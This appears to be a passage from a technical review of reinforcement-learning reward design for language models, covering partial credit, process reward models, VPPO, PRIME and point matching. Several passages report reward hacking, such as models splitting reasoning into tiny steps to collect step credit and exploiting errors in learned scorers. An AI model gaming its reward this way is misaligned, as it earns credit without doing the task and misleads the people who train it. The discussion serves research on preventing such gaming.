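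One way to make a prover is to let the model itself try $K$ times and count a success if any try is correct. If the model succeeds with probability $p$ on one try, the prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. Suppose the model succeeds 5% of the time from one step and 20% of the time from another, a gap of 15 points. With four tries, the chances are 19% and 59%, and the gap grows to 40 points. With 32 tries, the chances are 81% and almost 100%, and the gap shrinks to 19 points. Setlur and colleagues found that four tries worked best when they used the scores to guide a search for solutions.

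For reinforcement learning, they trained a scorer to predict progress and credited each step with $Q^{\pi}(s_h,a_h)+\alpha A^{\mu}(s_h,a_h)$. The first term is the usual credit from the final result under the model being trained, $\pi$. The second is the predicted progress, weighted by $\alpha$. In the example, the useful second step can gain credit even though the attempt fails.

The researchers tested this on Google's Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion weights. Accuracy on MATH was over 7% higher than with outcome rewards alone, whereas the researchers report that earlier automatic step scores had added only 1–2%. The models also reached the outcome-only level in about a sixth of the training iterations, not including the work of preparing the scorer.

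The best prover for both models was a fine-tuned version of the smaller model, although both soon outperformed it. A weak prover can therefore help a stronger model. But its limits also affect the reward, because a clever step that the prover can't build on is scored as no progress, or even as a setback.

### Step scores from final answers alone

Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, present a method called PRIME that needs neither annotators nor repeated endings. It builds on *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which describes a way to train a scorer on whole solutions and then read off a score for every step. The scorer is itself a language model, $\pi_\phi$, and its score for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a comparison with a reference model:

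$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

DPO uses the same quantity, and training raises it for correct solutions and lowers it for incorrect ones. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Each term serves as the reward for its token, and the terms within a step add up to a score for the step.

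Only a solution's total score has a label, so how that total is divided among the tokens depends on what the scorer learns across many solutions. A step that appears mostly in correct solutions will tend to score well, whether or not it helps.

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* reports experiments with 33,000 mathematics prompts and eight solutions to each, in which adding step-level labels to the training brought no further improvement. This fits Uesato and colleagues' finding that an outcome model learns to check steps. As in Lightman and colleagues' work, though, the experiments tested the scorer by using it to choose among sampled solutions.

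PRIME uses such a scorer in reinforcement learning and keeps training it. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the model writes a group of attempts at each prompt, and the correctness of their answers provides new labels for the scorer. The advantage combines the token rewards with the outcome reward, and compares each attempt with the average of the others. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* reports that methods that estimate success rates need about ten times as many samples for each step, which is too many to repeat throughout training.

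Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Base, PRIME improved the average score on several reasoning benchmarks by 15.1% over the supervised fine-tuned model. The resulting model also beat Qwen's own instruction-tuned model on seven benchmarks with a tenth as much training data. Because the baseline for the 15.1% is the model before reinforcement learning, the figure includes any gain that outcome rewards alone would have produced.

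PRIME also depends on some attempts succeeding. If every attempt at a problem fails, the scorer has no correct solution to that problem to learn from and can only apply what it learned from other problems. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) notes that PRIME works only with all-or-nothing outcomes. The paper's version instead learns from pairs of attempts at the same prompt, so it only needs one attempt to be better than the other.

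### Credit up to the first mistake

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, January 2026) introduces Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), which uses a process reward model only to find the first step that contains a mistake. There is a correct answer to which step that is, but a score of 0.6 for a step is hard to check because no one can say what the right number would have been.

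The researchers began by examining 3,000 failed attempts from training. By the scorer's judgement, 88% contained at least one correct step, and the correct opening made up 34% of the steps on average. They then sampled 32 attempts at each of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME. For eight problems, all 32 attempts failed, but the model reached the right answer when it continued from one of the correct openings. The researchers conclude that failure on hard problems often comes from going off course rather than from missing knowledge. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because each of these problems got up to 1,024 further tries (32 from each of 32 openings), which may account for some of the successes.

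In VPPO, every token of a correct attempt gets a credit of 1. In a failed attempt, the tokens of the correct opening get $\alpha$, which the team set to 0.5, and the rest get 0. The algorithm averages the credit over each attempt's tokens, averages those figures over the group, and subtracts the group average from each token's credit to get its advantage. If all eight attempts in a group fail and the correct opening makes up 34% of the tokens in each, the group average is 0.17, so tokens in the openings have an advantage of +0.33 and later tokens have −0.17. With an outcome reward, all these advantages would be zero.

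When most attempts succeed, subtracting the group average can penalise good openings. With six successes in a group of eight, the average is about 0.79, so a correct opening in a failed attempt gets −0.29. For the instruction-tuned model, the team replaced such negative values with zero.

Liu and colleagues compared VPPO with a version of GRPO that used only outcome rewards, and with two earlier ways of adding step scores. One mixes the average step score into the final reward, and the other gives failed attempts a reward based on their fraction of correct steps. The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks.

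| Model | Before RL | Outcome reward only | Average step score mixed in | Fraction of correct steps | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 20.2% | 33.7% | 31.8% | 32.4% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.8% | 36.6% | 35.2% | 35.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.1% | 42.9% | 39.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% |

VPPO beats outcome rewards by a small margin, 1.4 to 1.9 points, but does so on all three models. The two earlier methods mostly did worse than using no step scores. Both reduce the step scores to one number for the whole attempt, so a mistake gets the same credit as the good steps before it.

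The scorer was a published model with 7 billion weights, and using it made each training step take about a tenth longer. It scores each reasoning step, and the team treated the first step scoring below 0.8 as the first mistake. They chose that threshold using ProcessBench, a benchmark for locating errors. A solution therefore stops earning credit at an unusual but sound step that scores 0.7, although correctly restating the question still earns credit.

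The definition of a step also caused a problem. The prompt told the model to number its steps, and a program split the text at the numbers. When the team rewarded the whole correct opening, the model learned to split its reasoning into many tiny steps. If a long step contains an error near its end, splitting it turns most of the text into correct steps that earn credit. The team greatly reduced the splitting by leaving the last part of the opening unrewarded, with that part set to the same number of tokens as the prompt. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this length worked well in their tests but may not suit other cases.

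### Counting rubric items and tests

When an assistant has to look up records, compare them and write a summary, a judge can check each step separately. *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO* (Dumitru, Rane and colleagues, April 2026) describes training at Scale Labs that used a rubric, or list of items to check, for each task. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, marked each item as passed or failed. The reward was the fraction of essential items passed, so an attempt that passed three of five earned 0.6.

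The team trained Qwen2.5-14B on 3,000 tasks and tested it on MCP Atlas, where a model has to find and combine tools such as calendars, databases and e-mail. Coverage, the share of rubric items the model addresses, rose from 23.5% to 30.4%. The share of tasks on which it scored at least 0.75 rose from 7.7% to 17.3%. The trained model also made fewer failed tool calls and more often ended a task itself instead of reaching the length limit.

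Dumitru and colleagues credit the partial rewards, arguing that most training batches would have carried no signal without them. This is plausible, because if success meant scoring at least 0.75 and every training task were as hard as the average test task, 53% of groups of eight would contain no success at the start of training. But the team reports no run with a pass-or-fail reward, so the experiment can't separate the effect of partial credit from the effect of reinforcement learning on 3,000 relevant tasks.

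A rubric's score depends on what its items check. Dumitru and colleagues published a sample attempt at a task that required finding the earliest-resolved billing ticket and checking when the author of its first comment last logged in. The model looked up the comments, the author and the login time in a sensible order, but for ticket 46 instead of ticket 48. This attempt would pass an item that checks whether the model looked up the author, but fail one that checks for the right date. Dumitru and colleagues use both kinds of item because rewarding only the procedure would teach a model to perform the steps without regard to the result. They still have to choose how much each item should count. If four of five equally weighted items are lookups and the fifth is the answer, an attempt with a wrong answer can still earn 0.8.

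For code, the equivalent is the fraction of tests passed, which a program can calculate with little computation and without a judge. But tests are chosen to catch errors, so the number passed needn't match the amount of work done. Suppose a function has to check whether a number is prime, and seven of its ten tests use numbers that aren't. A program that always returns "no" scores 0.7, while a nearly complete solution with a typo that stops it from running scores 0. The fraction of tests passed is a good measure of progress only if programs that pass more tests are usually closer to working.

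### DeepSeek's objections and the answers since

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without learned scorers partly because of reward hacking. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the company also says that retraining them takes substantial computing power and complicates the training process. People at DeepSeek knew the method, since three of the researchers behind *Math-Shepherd* worked there.

Later work best addresses the point about retraining. PRIME updates its scorer with attempts and answer checks that reinforcement learning already produces. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related way to train a checker. The checker reads a solution, reasons about its steps, predicts whether the outcome is correct, and earns a reward only for the prediction. Training reinforces reasoning that judges the steps accurately because it leads to better predictions. This works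 to the extent that the outcome depends on the steps. A solution like the one about face masks would teach the checker to overlook the mistake.

The answers on reward hacking are less complete. Some methods reduce what a model can gain from a wrong score. PURE, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* also covers, uses the lowest step score in an attempt instead of the sum. If four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9, adding ten restatements of the question at 0.9 each would raise the sum from 2.7 to 11.7, but the minimum would stay at 0.1. VPPO ignores how high a step scores once it passes the threshold, but its models still learned to exploit the numbering of steps. As recently as May 2026, *VeriGate* warned against relying on process reward models as the main reward, because models can exploit regular errors in the reward models' scores.

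Instead of a learned scorer, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes using a program to check each step against a declared specification, such as the input and output types an operation must have. No one has to label steps, and persuasive wording can't make a wrong type pass the check. But a step can have the right type and still be useless, so the check, like human labels, measures validity rather than progress.

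Scoring steps accurately also remains difficult. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that existing process reward models typically failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than general language models prompted to criticise each step. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) says that precise step labels are still hard to obtain, and argues that researchers should judge a scorer by the model it trains. The VPPO results support this, since all the step-score methods compared there aimed to reward good reasoning, but most produced a worse model than outcome rewards did.

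DeepSeek's objection was specifically about large-scale training. R1-Zero's run took 10,400 steps with 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. Liu and colleagues' fixed scorer helped train models with 4 and 8 billion weights on a single set of mathematics problems. A longer run would give a stronger model more time to find the scorer's mistakes, and they didn't test how long the scorer would remain useful.

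## Can partial credit teach what the model almost never does?

In the experiments on step scores, outcome rewards produced most of the improvement, and step scores added a few points. The models in those experiments could already solve a fair share of their training problems. The larger claim for partial credit is that it can produce behaviour the learner would otherwise hardly ever show, as Skinner claimed for shaping. Researchers disagree about whether this happens in language models, partly because they mean different things by "hardly ever".

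### What outcome rewards do to rare successes

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that current reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at what it could already do and teaches it nothing fundamentally new. The paper compares base models with versions trained using outcome rewards, on mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

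A model can get better on average and still lose problems. Here is an invented example with two problems:

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, before training | 20% | 1% | 10.5% |
| One attempt, after training | 90% | 0.01% | 45% |
| 256 attempts, before training | almost 100% | 92% | 96% |
| 256 attempts, after training | almost 100% | 2.5% | 51% |

In one run by Yue and colleagues, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily. On Minerva, training increased both the number of problems that a 7-billion-weight model nearly always solved and the number it never solved. Reduced variety in the output explains some of the loss in pass@k. When the team raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

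With hundreds of attempts, a model might reach some correct answers by luck, so the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the base model's lead on that benchmark.

Yue and colleagues also claim that the trained model's solutions already lie within the range of what the base model writes. They tested this with perplexity, which measures how surprising a text $y_1,\dots,y_T$ is to a model:

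$$\text{PPL}=\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)^{-1/T}$$

For two AIME problems, researchers sampled 16 solutions each from the base model and the trained model, then measured the base model's perplexity on all of them. The trained model's solutions fell at the low end of the range, so under the base model they were no less likely per token, on average, than its own most typical solutions. Two problems are a small sample, though, and perplexity averages over tokens, so it can hide one unlikely but decisive step. In a 1,000-token solution, a single token to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%, even though the base model would almost never write that solution.

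By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model that learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that imitating a stronger model can add new reasoning patterns. They limit their negative finding to current methods and suggest that better exploration or interaction over several turns might change it. They studied training that rewarded final results, so their experiments don't directly test partial credit.

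*The Coverage Principle* (2025) studies the same limit theoretically. It describes coverage as necessary and sufficient for the success of both post-training and best-of-N, which means sampling N answers and keeping the best. Next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage, although the usual measure of how well a model predicts text can be a poor guide to its later performance.

### Building coverage one point at a time

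Suppose a task consists of ten independent subproblems and the model solves each of them half the time. Only one attempt in 1,024 solves all ten. If attempts are sampled in groups of eight and only a full solution is rewarded, about one group in 128 contains attempts with different rewards and so provides any training signal. With a point for each subproblem, the average attempt scores five, and all eight attempts tie, leaving no signal, in only about one group in 50,000.

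If this training raises the success rate on each subproblem to 70%, the model solves the whole task 2.8% of the time, and about a fifth of the groups contain a complete success. At 90% per subproblem, it solves the whole task 35% of the time, which is often enough for an outcome reward to work well. Partial credit would then have taught the model to produce full solutions, which it rarely produced at the start.

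Partial credit still requires the model to sometimes make the next bit of progress, even if it never reaches the whole solution. If the model never solves the tenth subproblem, training can raise its average to nine points while its success rate stays at zero. Most real tasks also have no natural list of independent parts. Experiments therefore have to show both that the model can take the steps being rewarded and that those steps lead to the goal.

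### A warm-up that ends

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, looked for a task that could not have appeared in the model's pre-training data. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. A factory's working parts are pullers, which remove a piece of tape from the front and route the robot by the colour of that piece, and painters, which add a piece to the end. The team invented a text language for these factories and wrote new puzzles. The family of puzzles they studied most closely had 742 for training and 100 for testing, each requiring a program that accepts only tapes containing a particular sequence of colours.

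Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a post-trained model with 4 billion weights, solved none of them within 128 attempts. The team then trained it in three ways:

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| All tests passed, or nothing | Stays at zero |
| Fraction of tests passed | The reward rises for about 100 steps and levels off, with under 0.01% of programs fully correct |
| Fraction of tests passed, then all or nothing | Under 1% fully correct for about 450 more steps, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

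After the combined training, the model solved the test puzzles completely. Sun and colleagues call the sudden improvement grokking, researchers' term for when a network abruptly begins to generalise after a long period without visible progress.

The size of the run helps explain the long wait. Each training step used 768 attempts, 16 at each of 48 puzzles. Even if only 0.01% of programs were fully correct after the warm-up, a success would turn up about once in 13 steps. A lone success in a group of 16 has an advantage of +0.94, so the model learns a good deal from each one. The warm-up raised the success rate from a level too low for the team to detect to one that an outcome reward could use, but it didn't teach the model to solve the puzzles.

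Ending the warm-up withdraws the earlier reward, as Skinner did. This matters because a program can pass many of the tests without containing the right idea, as the middle row of the table shows. As long as such programs earn most of the reward, training does little to move the model away from them.

Sun and colleagues present the result as evidence against Yue and colleagues. Their first run is consistent with the sceptics' view, though, since outcome rewards alone taught the model nothing. The combined run raised pass@128 from zero to 100%. At least by the measure that Yue and colleagues use, this is a real exception to the claim that reinforcement learning only makes existing successes more frequent. The initial score of zero doesn't prove that the model had no chance of success, but if the team made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles, the model's average success rate was probably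 below one in 4,000.

The warm-up failed on a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles. The fraction of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off, and the model never wrote a fully correct program. Sun and colleagues conclude that success depends on the model's capacity and the family's difficulty, but they give no way to predict which families the warm-up will work on.

They also tried easier puzzles in place of the warm-up. Practice on puzzles about matching patterns of colours prepared the model for the target family, but practice on equally difficult puzzles about reading colours as binary numbers did not. With partial credit, no one has to find a suitable related task. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for training on easier tasks first, and its title is a direct reply to Yue and colleagues.

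In a separate experiment, the team trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The model could already solve some of the basic problems, so an outcome reward was enough. After training on separate skills, such as a moving box or gravity, it solved 60–70% of problems that combined two of them, compared with almost none before. Its success rate stayed near zero on problems that needed a different idea, such as finding a starting state that makes the ball's path repeat exactly. The model seems to learn new combinations of known skills much more easily than new ideas.

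The other replies that Sun and colleagues discuss are less clear-cut. A project called ProRL reported that prolonged training extended a model's abilities on letter puzzles that the base model did badly on. Sun and colleagues object that such evidence often comes from training on large mixtures of problems, which makes it hard to tell what the model learned and from which problems.

### A film quotation

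Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) controlled coverage directly in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They used reinforcement learning to train models to produce a film line that compares life to a box of chocolates. Before this training, they fine-tuned two versions of each model, one so that it produced the line more often and the other so that it never did.

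The outcome reward required the exact line. The partial reward measured closeness by edit distance $D$, the number of single characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn the answer into the quotation:

$$r=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{D}{n}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the length of the longer text. The quotation has 68 characters, so an answer with one wrong letter still earns 0.985. The table shows how often the unaltered models produced the line exactly.

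| Model | Before | After outcome reward | After partial reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.5% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Partial credit helped most in the two middle rows, where success was rare but still observable. Clay and colleagues describe the outcome reward as failing entirely for Qwen3-1.7B, although by their own figures it raised the success rate twentyfold. Where success was already common, partial credit could do harm. The version of Qwen3-1.7B that had practised the quotation ended up less exact with the partial reward than with the outcome reward, probably because near misses lost so little reward.

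Qwen3-8B is the most informative case. It never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples before training, and rewarding it by edit distance did not help. Clay and colleagues attribute this to the model never generating the line during training, but that can't be the full explanation, because a reward for closeness doesn't require the exact line. More likely, improving the score didn't lead the model toward the quotation. An answer can share more letters with the quotation without its words becoming any more similar, and a long answer scores close to zero whatever it contains.

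### One competition problem

The result that drew the strongest conclusion came from a problem in the 2025 AIME. It asks how many pairs of whole numbers $x$ and $y$ between −100 and 100 satisfy

$$12x^2-xy-6y^2=0$$

The left side factors into $(3x+2y)(4x-3y)$, so one of the two factors must be zero. The first gives 67 pairs and the second gives 51. Both lists include (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117. Someone who forgets the overlap gets 118.

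Clay and colleagues wrote five milestones for this problem and had a 32-billion-parameter language model check each attempt for them. Setting up the algebra earned 0.05, finding the relations between $x$ and $y$ another 0.05, handling the limits correctly 0.10, counting one of the cases 0.15, and subtracting the overlap 0.25, for a total of 0.6. The correct answer earned 1, and the answer 118 earned 0.6. Attempts that repeated themselves or didn't mark a final answer lost points. Later milestones earned more so that training would favor attempts that continued past the first few steps.

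The team trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and sampled 128 answers from each:

| Version | Before | After outcome reward | After partial reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned toward the answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unaltered | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Fine-tuned away from the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The unaltered model improved greatly with partial credit. With the outcome reward, it gave 13 correct answers instead of five, a difference that chance could nearly explain. Clay and colleagues report that in its successful attempts, the model combined partial steps into valid solutions that differed from the one they had used for fine-tuning.

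They conclude that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behaviours with "vanishing support" in the base model, and that this contradicts Yue and colleagues. But a success rate of 3.9% isn't vanishing, since at that rate 27% of groups of eight contain a correct answer and the model's pass@128 is over 99%. By Yue and colleagues' standard, the base model could already solve the problem, and partial credit taught it to do so reliably. The experiment shows that partial credit can improve reliability far more than an outcome reward, which is valuable but doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues.

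With an outcome reward, Qwen2-7B went from 3.5% to 99.9% on the quotation, though it made no visible progress for about the first 40 steps. So a starting rate of a few per cent is not in itself too low for an outcome reward to work. The mathematics run, where the outcome reward failed, may have needed more steps or different settings.

The bottom row tests the claim about vanishing support more directly, and the claim fails there. The suppressed model's average reward climbed to about 0.6, but it never gave the right answer. Clay and colleagues take the rise as a sign that it relearned the intermediate steps. It may have, but the answer 118 earns 0.6 with or without good reasoning, so the score doesn't show whether the model understands the solution or has settled on a wrong number. A wrong answer can earn at most 0.6. Once every attempt in a group scores 0.6, all the advantages are zero,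 and only an attempt that happens to answer 117 could restart learning.

Across the two tasks, six models started with no observed successes, and all six finished at zero with both kinds of reward. Five of these cases are unusual because the team had trained the models to avoid the target, which may leave a model in a worse state than simple ignorance would. The sixth model, Qwen3-8B, had no such training.

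The mathematics experiment also had advantages that ordinary training lacks. It used a single problem, and whoever wrote the milestones knew the solution and the most likely mistake. Clay and colleagues say the result shows complex generalisation, but they tested the model on the same problem they trained it on. Because 117 earned full marks every time, the model could have improved partly by memorising it.

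### Points along a reference solution

Progressive point matching, the method that Fu and colleagues propose, extends this kind of reward to thousands of problems. For each mathematics problem, one language model writes a reference solution. A model then lists the points that the solution reaches, usually between six and twelve, and notes which later points make earlier ones unnecessary. During training, a program divides each attempt into segments, either the turns of a conversation or four stretches of equal length. A judge counts the points reached by the end of each segment. If $m_k$ is the count after segment $k$, that segment earns

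$$r_k=m_k-m_{k-1},\qquad m_0=0$$

A segment that only repeats earlier results therefore earns nothing. The algorithm compares these rewards across a group of attempts, as GRPO does, and gives each segment its own advantage.

Fu and colleagues' proof that the best policies stay the best requires every correct answer to earn all the points, whatever route it takes. Their practical instructions don't quite ensure this. In the prompt that produces the links between points, they warn against letting a final answer replace particular derivations or case analyses. In the prompt's example, no later point replaces the first of ten, so a correct solution that omits the first point would score nine out of ten.

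They also prove how much clearer the training signal becomes. The policy-gradient update from a single attempt is a noisy estimate of the right direction. Its signal-to-noise ratio is the average of that estimate divided by its standard deviation. Suppose a task has $n$ points, and the model reaches each with probability $p$ once it has reached everything that point depends on. Leaving out constant factors, the ratio is:

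| Reward | Independent subproblems | Each step depends on the one before |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | $p^{n/2}$ | $p^{n/2}$ |
| Points, credited to the whole attempt | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| Points, credited to the turn that earned them | $n^{1/2}$ | constant |

The number of attempts needed for an equally clear update is proportional to the inverse square of the ratio. If the earlier task had 20 subproblems instead of 10, still with even odds on each, training on the outcome would take about 1,000 times as many attempts. Crediting points to the whole attempt would take twice as many, and crediting them to each turn would take half as many.

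Crediting each turn separately matters because a single score for the whole attempt can penalize correct turns. If an attempt solves four of the ten subproblems when the average is five, the algorithm makes all of its turns less likely, including the four correct solutions. With turn-level credit, a correct solution scores 1 against an average of 0.5, so it gets a positive advantage and becomes more likely. The theorem assumes that success at one point is independent of success at others, and turn-level credit helps less on some less regular tasks.

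Experiments on two artificial tasks agree with the theory. The first was a series of separate arithmetic puzzles, and for each one the model had to write an equation that makes a target from four given numbers. The second was a series of operations on a grid of numbers, each starting from the previous result. On both tasks, the model learned faster with point matching than with outcome rewards, and the gap grew with the number of steps. The gap grew more slowly on the grid task, as the theorem predicts.

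### Where longer problems favour partial credit

The team next used GSM-Infinite, which generates word problems whose length $n$ is the number of steps between the given facts and the answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 400 million tokens with each method. Verifree, one of the alternatives, rewards reasoning that makes the reference solution more probable. With the process reward, a judge checks whether each segment is logically correct.

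| Method | $n=8$ | $n=16$ | $n=24$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.134 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Outcome reward | 0.684 | 0.084 | 0.091 |
| Verifree | 0.828 | 0.126 | 0.098 |
| Process reward | 0.329 | 0.075 | 0.080 |
| Point matching, whole attempt | 0.758 | 0.334 | 0.089 |
| Point matching, by segment | 0.652 | 0.415 | 0.191 |

At eight steps, the outcome reward did slightly better than point matching by segment, and Verifree did best. The model already solved 13% of those problems, so partial credit wasn't necessary. At 16 steps, point matching did about five times as well as the outcome reward. At 24 steps, it did twice as well as the outcome reward, but only when it credited segments. The process reward did poorly at every length, which supports the distinction between correct steps and steps that make progress.

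The result at 24 steps depends on more than partial credit. Fu and colleagues added an ordinary outcome reward to the points, and without it the success rate was 0.063, hardly better than before training. They say this reward helps the model learn to format its answers and finish within the token limit. Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation also lowered the success rate, to 0.071. These results fit Sun and colleagues' finding that the fraction of tests passed was a useful start but not enough.

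Results on ordinary mathematics were less consistent. The team trained Qwen3-4B on problems from a dataset called Polaris, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, and tested it with 16,000:

| Method | AIME 2025, one attempt | AIME 2025, eight attempts | HMMT 2025, one attempt | HMMT 2025, eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.0% | 74.0% | 34.6% | 56.9% |
| Imitating reference solutions | 9.8% | 24.6% | 6.0% | 17.5% |
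| Outcome reward | 56.0% | 72.7% | 35.4% | 55.6% |
| Verifree | 56.9% | 75.7% | 35.8% | 57.8% |
| Point matching | 53.5% | 74.8% | 37.9% | 59.8% |

Point matching did best on HMMT, another competition, but scored lower than outcome rewards on the AIME with a single attempt per problem. Outcome rewards lowered pass@8 slightly below the untrained model's on both competitions, much as Yue and colleagues would expect, while point matching raised it slightly. These gaps are small, given that one AIME problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

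The second row shows why imitation isn't always an easy alternative. Yue and colleagues' distilled model learned from a teacher's full reasoning, but Fu and colleagues' model lost most of its ability when it imitated finished solutions, which leave out the searching and checking. Point matching uses information from the same solutions but lets the model reach each point through its own reasoning.

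### Problems with almost no successes

For the hardest test, the team started with 601 problems that a model had failed to solve in 16 attempts with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. They kept the 382 that the model could sometimes finish after reading ten paragraphs of a reference solution. So the model could already sometimes complete the later part of these problems, and the test excludes the 219 that it could not finish even with that help.

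Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with limits of about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens and tested it with a limit of 16,000, apparently on the same problems. In the table, "no shortcuts" means the model earned no credit for points it made unnecessary by reaching a later point or the answer. POPE, the best of the other methods, gives the model the beginning of a reference solution during part of its training.

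| Method and training limit | One attempt | Eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Outcome reward, 4,000 | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| POPE, 4,000 | 1.2% | 6.3% |
| Point matching without shortcuts, 4,000 | 2.1% | 9.3% |
| Point matching, 4,000 | 3.5% | 14.8% |
| Outcome reward, 8,000 | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Point matching, 8,000 | 3.9% | 12.5% |

Outcome rewards changed nothing, because only about 0.2% of attempts gave the algorithm anything to learn from. With point matching, about 95% of attempts did. Requiring the model to reach the points in the reference solution's order removed the benefit. With the 4,000-token limit, that version succeeded on only 0.04% of single attempts, perhaps because the model would rarely reach some of the points by itself.

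The longer training limit helped less than one might expect because the model trained with 8,000 tokens began guessing early, which Fu and colleagues associate with medium-length limits. With 4,000 tokens, the model never solved a problem before training, so all its early reward came from intermediate points and it had no incentive to guess early. They report that the shorter limit produced the better model, but this is true only for eight attempts; for one attempt, the model trained with the longer limit was slightly ahead.

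The best of these models succeeds about nine times as often as before training, but still fails on more than 96% of single attempts. It is less clear whether it learned to solve problems that the original model could not. If the original model had the same 0.4% chance on every problem, it would match the trained model's 14.8% with 40 attempts instead of eight. Its successes were less evenly spread across problems, so it would need more than 40. Yue and colleagues compared models at 128 attempts and beyond, where untrained models tend to catch up, but Fu and colleagues' comparison stops at eight.

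## In what order should tasks and hints be given?

Partial credit changes how an engineer scores a problem that the model can't yet solve. An engineer can instead keep the pass-or-fail reward and choose which problems the model attempts and how much of each solution it sees first. Both choices affect the success rate, which determines how much the model can learn from a group of attempts.

### How much a problem can teach

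Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p$. The average reward is then $p$, so a success has an advantage of $1-p$ and a failure has an advantage of $-p$. The average squared advantage is

$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p)$$

This is also the variance of the reward, the usual measure of how much the reward differs between attempts. The variance is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5, but only 0.0099 when $p$ is 0.01 or 0.99, and zero when the model always fails or always succeeds.

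*Prompt replay* (2026), following earlier work by Foster and colleagues, uses the variance to limit how much a model can be expected to learn from a small update. The expected improvement is roughly proportional to the squared length of the gradient, which has an upper limit proportional to the variance. This limit is about 25 times higher for a problem that the model solves half the time than for one that it solves 1% or 99% of the time.

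Many versions of GRPO also divide the advantages by the standard deviation, which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. For large groups, *SPPO* (2026) gives the scaled advantage as $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for a success and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for a failure:

| Success rate | Variance | Scaled advantage of a success | Scaled advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | +9.95 | −0.10 |
| 50% | 0.25 | +1 | −1 |
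| 99% | 0.0099 | +0.10 | −9.95 |

A rare success therefore gets a much larger push than a common one. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) argues that this widens the range of useful problems, because the size of the update then varies with $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which at a success rate of 1% is still a fifth of its peak. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that, in a simplified model of GRPO, the success rate itself changes at a speed proportional to $[p(1-p)]^{3/2}$, which at 1% is less than a hundredth of its peak. The two results are compatible, because the same change in the weights moves a probability less when that probability is close to zero or one.

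All these formulas peak at a success rate of one half, but they describe averages over many attempts. At a success rate of 1%, most groups of eight attempts contain no success, and no scaling helps those groups. *DRIFT* (2026) therefore sets its limits by how often a group contains both successes and failures. When the success rate is between 20% and 80%, at least 83.2% of groups contain both.

Variance measures how fast a model can learn from a problem, not how much it can improve. A model that solves one problem 1% of the time and another 99% of the time can gain 99 percentage points on the first but only one on the second, although the variance is the same. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (Zhu and Han, 2026) cites a study in which the hardest problems produced the largest gains.

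### Choosing the next problem

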